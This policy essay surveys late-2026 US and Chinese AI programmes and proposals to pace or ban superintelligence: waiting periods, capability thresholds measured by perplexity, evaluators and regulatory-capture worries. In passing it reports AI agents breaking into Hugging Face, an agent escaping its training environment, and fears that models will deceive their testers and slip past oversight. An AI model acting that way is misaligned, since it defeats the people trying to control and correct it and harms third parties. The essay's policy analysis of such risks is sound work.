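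Observers expected Trump and Xi to meet again on September 24, two days after Trump's UN speech. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) assessed Chinese AI in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* partly because the two leaders might discuss AI governance. Participants in Tanner and colleagues' meeting thought that progress depended on narrow subjects, such as how to respond when someone misuses an open-weight model and how to report AI risks that could spread through the financial system.

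Narrow agreements of this kind suit both governments. If criminals used a Chinese open-weight model to attack American banks, both countries would want to know quickly which version was used and how the attack worked. They could exchange that information without accepting a common regulator or giving up their chips. Other countries would benefit if the two shared what they learned, but would have no say in what they shared.

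### Two offers to one hospital

Suppose the invented hospital from the first section is in Kenya. WAICO might introduce it to a Chinese supplier or train two of its engineers, and the hospital could run a published Chinese model on its own machines. An American company might sell it a better model with good support. Either way, the hospital would have to pay for computers or subscriptions. If it rented the model, neither WAICO's agreement nor Pax Silica's declaration would give it a right to continued service, so it would have to rely on its contract and keep a backup.

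The table compares the two programmes as they stood in late 2026.

| | China's programme | The American programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls AI | Each state within its borders; Chinese companies decide which models to publish, under Chinese law | American companies, subject to US law and national-security orders; no international authority |
| Who gets access | Anyone who can download and run open weights; developing countries that receive Chinese training or services | Paying customers and partner countries that US export rules allow; anyone who can run American open weights |
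| On what terms | Licences for open models; dues for WAICO members; China sets the amount of its aid | Commercial contracts and, for some chips and models, US export licences |
| What is enforceable | WAICO dues and notice of withdrawal, once the agreement is in force; no duty to share AI or keep it under human control | US export law and private contracts; no duty under Pax Silica to keep supplying partners |

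## Limits on superintelligence proposed by companies, legislators and employees

China's and America's programmes both concern access to existing AI. In the second half of 2026, the people building the next models were asking whether anyone would be able to control them. By the end of November, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for limits on their own industry, more than a thousand AI company employees had asked for a way to slow it down, and two members of Congress had proposed a ban on superintelligence.

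### Overseeing something smarter than the overseer

The nurse in the invented hospital can see from looking at a patient that an urgency score is wrong, but an engineer overseeing a system that is better than she is at nearly everything may have no comparable check. If the system recommends a change to the power grid for reasons she can't follow, she has to approve or refuse it without being able to judge whether it is sound. If control means being able to set goals and reliably achieve them, she may lose control even while the off switch still works, because she doesn't know when to use it.

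On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Asilomar meeting of 2017, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be safe and controllable. Mary-Anne Williams, an Australian professor who signed it, wrote in Asia Times that the other signatories ranged from the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell to Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser.

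The institute's Asilomar principles had accepted superintelligence on condition that it served all of humanity, whereas the new statement made controllability a condition for building it. Williams argued that regulators had focused on applications, such as biased hiring tools, and neglected the companies' declared goal. She thought the danger was that a system would follow its instructions too literally. If told to end climate change, for example, it might eliminate humans because they cause it. She also argued that better medicine and education don't require superintelligence. Anthropic's Dario Amodei expects more from advanced AI, and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

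The statement was not binding and did not specify who would decide whether scientists agreed or the public had accepted the risk. Its concern became more immediate in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, cited the break-in as a sign of growing risk, along with early evidence that the company's next model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules.

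Allen (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, summarised a colleague's interviews with more than two dozen sources about unease at the leading AI laboratories. Many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. One researcher expected models smarter than people to "be able to trick us successfully", which would defeat many existing safeguards. Others thought the problem could be fixed. The sources were not a random sample of employees, and the internal models had not yet far surpassed people in almost every field.

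In a passage from November 30, reproduced in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), OpenAI's leaders also wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI, one whose goals matched people's, might be beyond human control if it was far beyond human understanding. A patient with a brilliant and kind doctor may similarly get excellent treatment without being able to direct it.

### What each proposal would require

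The proposals differ in what would trigger a duty, what the duty would require, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that failed to comply.

| Proposal | Trigger | Duty | Who would check | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | None fixed; it concerns AI that automates AI development | The US government should back an international effort to build tools for pacing that work | Not settled | None |
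| Amodei's plan for Congress, November 2026 | Training a new frontier model or using it inside the company | Risk assessment, outside testing, evaluators inside the company, and a wait before a much stronger model helps build the next | Government agencies, testers they license, and the evaluators | The government could block training, internal use or release |
| Anthropic's own wait, November 2026 | Finishing a model that advances the frontier | Not using it for 14 days in research on improving AI | Anthropic | None |
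| OpenAI's proposal, November 2026 | Approaching a capability threshold | Showing that safeguards are sufficient before going further | Not specified | Not specified |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Superintelligence, or listed "precursor" traits | Not building such systems, and pausing advanced AI development | Presumably a new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The banned work would be illegal |

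The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on July 28. Constantin counts 1,134 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. They asked for the means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, not for an immediate slowdown. The request was modest, but a government can't enforce a limit on automated research if it can't see how much of the research AI is doing.

AI companies moved towards their employees' position in September. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei called for slower progress, and that within nine hours on one Saturday the four biggest laboratories endorsed the idea. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models that month after an agent escaped from its closed training environment. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* asked for international standards, common measurements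 and a shared way to report incidents. AI companies also agreed with the White House, in an Accord on Super Intelligence, to develop safety standards.

The leading companies spoke again on November 30, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Amodei (2026) went into the most detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. He regards this as a matter of degree. AI already writes code and filters data at Anthropic, and at the far end a model would design its successor with no person involved or able to understand the result.

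Amodei proposed a waiting period to keep companies away from that end. Companies could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would look for dangers including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Resident evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. Amodei also wanted legislation to moderate the whole industry's pace, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

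These rules would apply inside the company, which matters because the most capable systems may never go on sale. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, applies to high-risk systems while people are using them. Amodei would let the government block a model that posed an "unacceptable risk to the public", but only through a defined procedure that prevented arbitrary or secret decisions. The abrupt suspension in June gave Anthropic reason to want such a procedure.

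The hard part is deciding which risks are unacceptable. In a confidential draft that Politico obtained, Anthropic suggested blocking a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. A numerical threshold limits officials' discretion, but someone still has to predict the harm. If a model misled its testers without hurting anyone, that would be a warning that it may be hard to control, but a regulator might be unable to link the deception to a particular number of deaths.

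In OpenAI's shorter proposal, Altman and Greg Brockman want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and proof of adequate safeguards before a company passes each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* recounts an earlier proposal, made with their then colleague Ilya Sutskever, to have such limits set democratically. Their new post leaves the decision to society but doesn't describe how society would make it.

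The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, imposes the firmest duty and has the widest reach. The magazine Reason argued in November 2026, in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, that the act would cover systems already in use. Any law that bans warning signs of superintelligence risks this, because an ordinary programming assistant may show the same signs. But a ban that applied only once superintelligence existed might come too late to enforce. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement.

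### Perplexity as a measure of capability

Limiting a model's capability requires a way to measure that capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that all AI companies use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. To calculate perplexity, a tester takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

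perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

where N is the number of tokens and p₁ to p_N are those probabilities. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 scores 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four equally likely tokens. One that gives each a probability of 1/2 scores 2. A model that gives one token 1/2 and the next 1/8 also scores 4, because the formula averages logarithms. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

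OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. The figures below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The right-hand column converts them, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
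| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

The steps look small, but each score is an average over many tokens, most of which may be easy to predict. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores showed competitors where OpenAI stood. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, welcomed the scores and called perplexity a natural basis for limits. Its advantage over counting chips is that it would reflect the improvement if a company used a more efficient training method to build a stronger model on the same hardware.

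Scores from different laboratories are hard to compare, partly because each divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms add up to 80 for both. One divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80:

- first model: 80 / 100 = 0.80, a perplexity of 2.23
- second model: 80 / 80 = 1.00, a perplexity of 2.72

The second model appears much worse, though it is just as good. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, but the choice of text would still matter. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), and other companies' models may be less familiar with OpenAI's programming style. A model trained on the test text would also score too well. A neutral body could keep a secret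 test set and run every company's models on it, if the companies gave it access.

Perplexity can also miss dangerous abilities. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although they came almost three years apart. In that time OpenAI improved its models mainly through later training and by teaching them to reason step by step. A company at the limit could therefore keep improving its models in those later stages without changing its score. Running ten thousand copies of a model together, or giving one copy better hacking tools, would not change the score either.

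Perplexity is an average, so it can also hide a narrow skill. If a model became much better at designing viruses, that might affect one token in a million and barely change the average. Nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear at which score, a point the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made about OpenAI's graph. Perplexity is more useful for deciding when to test a model closely than as evidence that the model is safe.

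### How much time a wait would buy

Anthropic began a waiting period that no law required. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on improving AI. It also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Amodei acknowledged 14 days was much shorter than the wait he had called for.

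Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model from his organisation, the AI Futures Project, to estimate how much different delays would slow AI progress. If every frontier developer had to wait 60 to 90 days from January 2027, AI would fully automate AI research about two months later than otherwise, and nearly all office work three and a half to five months later. A 14-day wait would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. Postponing one round of pretraining by six weeks would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days.

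These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, but short delays make sense. A company that sets its newest model aside can continue its research with the previous one, which may be nearly as good. The mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei's offer was like slowing down to 85. If AI would reach a dangerous level after six more generations of models, as Häggström supposed, the six waits would add up to 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

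Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly over how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Amodei believes careful companies can make the risks very small, and calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He would protect the American lead with controls on chips and on China's remote use of data centres. Lifland expects safety work to take many years, far longer than the American lead will last, so he wants the United States to pause and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. A few well-used months could be valuable if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is right, domestic waiting periods are useful practice and cannot be the main plan.

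### Capture, movable limits and institutions

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*). The term means that an industry shapes its own regulation to protect itself from competitors. Sacks had already argued in September that the companies could slow down without permission from Washington (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He wanted product liability, instead of a system of approvals, to discipline the companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

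The suspicion is reasonable because compliance has fixed costs. If evaluators and security cost $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its recent rate, but half the revenue of a company earning $100 million. Applying the rules only to frontier models would spare most small companies, but not one trying to reach the frontier. The concern extends beyond Trump's allies. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, rejected Trump's view that no regulation was needed, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

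Two parts of Amodei's plan count against the charge that Anthropic is seeking protection. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the new rules should not shield a company from lawsuits. A company looking for protection would more likely ask for one weak national law and immunity. Amodei also answers the argument that companies can simply slow down by saying that a single defector could still endanger the public. Liability deters some carelessness, but a court can award damages only after the harm, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. These replies support having a law, but they don't show that Anthropic should write it.

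Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, read the two principles in OpenAI's plan as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. A limit can still be binding if it is raised over time. For example, operators of a new nuclear reactor raise its power in stages and must pass tests at each stage before going higher. This is a real limit because an inspector can refuse to let them continue. OpenAI has not specified who could refuse in its case, so for now Downes is right.

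The standard of comparison is also unstable. Altman wants the limits to rise as safety methods improve and "as human capabilities grow". If human capabilities include what people can do with AI's help, each new model raises the limit for the next one. People might then be able to do more every year while understanding less of how it was done. A fixed standard would avoid this problem, such as whether experts without AI assistance can follow a model's reasons in a sample of important decisions.

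In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on its capabilities. They call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI's risks. The invented hospital's paper protocol is a small example of such resilience.

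Resilience and limits are compatible, and money spent on backups is useful even if superintelligence never arrives. But slow adoption protects society only from systems that cannot cause harm until people adopt them. The agent that led OpenAI to pause training in September escaped before any customer could buy it. If the most serious failures begin inside laboratories, institutions outside them may have little time to respond. This is a reason to start institutional reform with the laboratories, through evaluators and duties to report incidents.

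### Control by a few

Limits agreed among the leading companies could keep AI under human control but leave that control with very few people. The effect on this concentration depends on the kind of limit. A ceiling on capability would help smaller developers catch up, because the leaders would have to stop there until someone raised it. An equal waiting period would slow all developers and leave their order much the same. Requiring expensive safeguards at each threshold would favour the richest companies.

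Strict thresholds would also be hard to combine with open weights. Once a developer publishes a model, nobody can make its users wait 60 days before using it to build another. A government that wanted to enforce the thresholds would probably forbid publishing models above a certain level. The most capable models would then remain club goods controlled by a few companies and governments. Amodei's proposed controls on China would narrow the group further, to what he calls democracies.

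An agreement among companies alone would be the worst way to set limits, because outsiders would have no right to enforce it and it would invite more antitrust suits. A law would make the limits public and let voters replace the people who set them. But it would also give one government the power to decide what the strongest models may do, and the suspension in June showed how that government can treat foreigners.

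Who checks compliance with a limit matters as much as where the limit is set. In November OpenAI let four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine its safeguards from within. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Anthropic has similar evaluators. These evaluators can find problems that outsiders would not see, but the companies can stop inviting them. A law could let a public body choose the evaluators and require companies to admit them. It could also require companies to publish perplexity scores and serious incidents, so that people in other countries would at least know what the leading laboratories had built.

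An international inspectorate would spread control more widely, but at the UN in September Trump had ruled out global control of AI. Cooperation with China may be possible on a smaller scale, and Amodei credited the White House with taking steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

AI leaders do not all seem to agree that people should stay in control permanently. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported a dispute over whether people should willingly step aside for a utopia run by AI. Amodei himself has warned against "surrendering human free will" to AI, according to a Newsweek headline. If people freely handed every important decision to a wise machine, those alive at the handover would be making a final choice for everyone born later, which is also a way for a few to hold control.

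### Public opinion and the next Congress

Americans appear to want slower AI development. AP-NORC, a polling centre, titled its October 2026 survey *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. But people who hold that view might be satisfied by Anthropic's 14 days or only by a ban, and they might trust Congress, the companies or neither to set the limit.

In an older survey that addressed superintelligence more directly, the Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The institute was campaigning for a prohibition at the time, and few people would object to waiting for proof of safety when the question mentions no downside. Respondents might have answered differently if the question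 had also mentioned delayed medical treatments or China's progress. Both surveys covered only Americans, although the systems would affect everyone.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and the Senate leadership has called AI a top priority. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, told Stanton that voters had shown in the midterm elections that they were "unhappy about AI". Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expected the Trump administration to veto whatever Congress passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so any of these limits would need considerable Republican support to become law before 2029.
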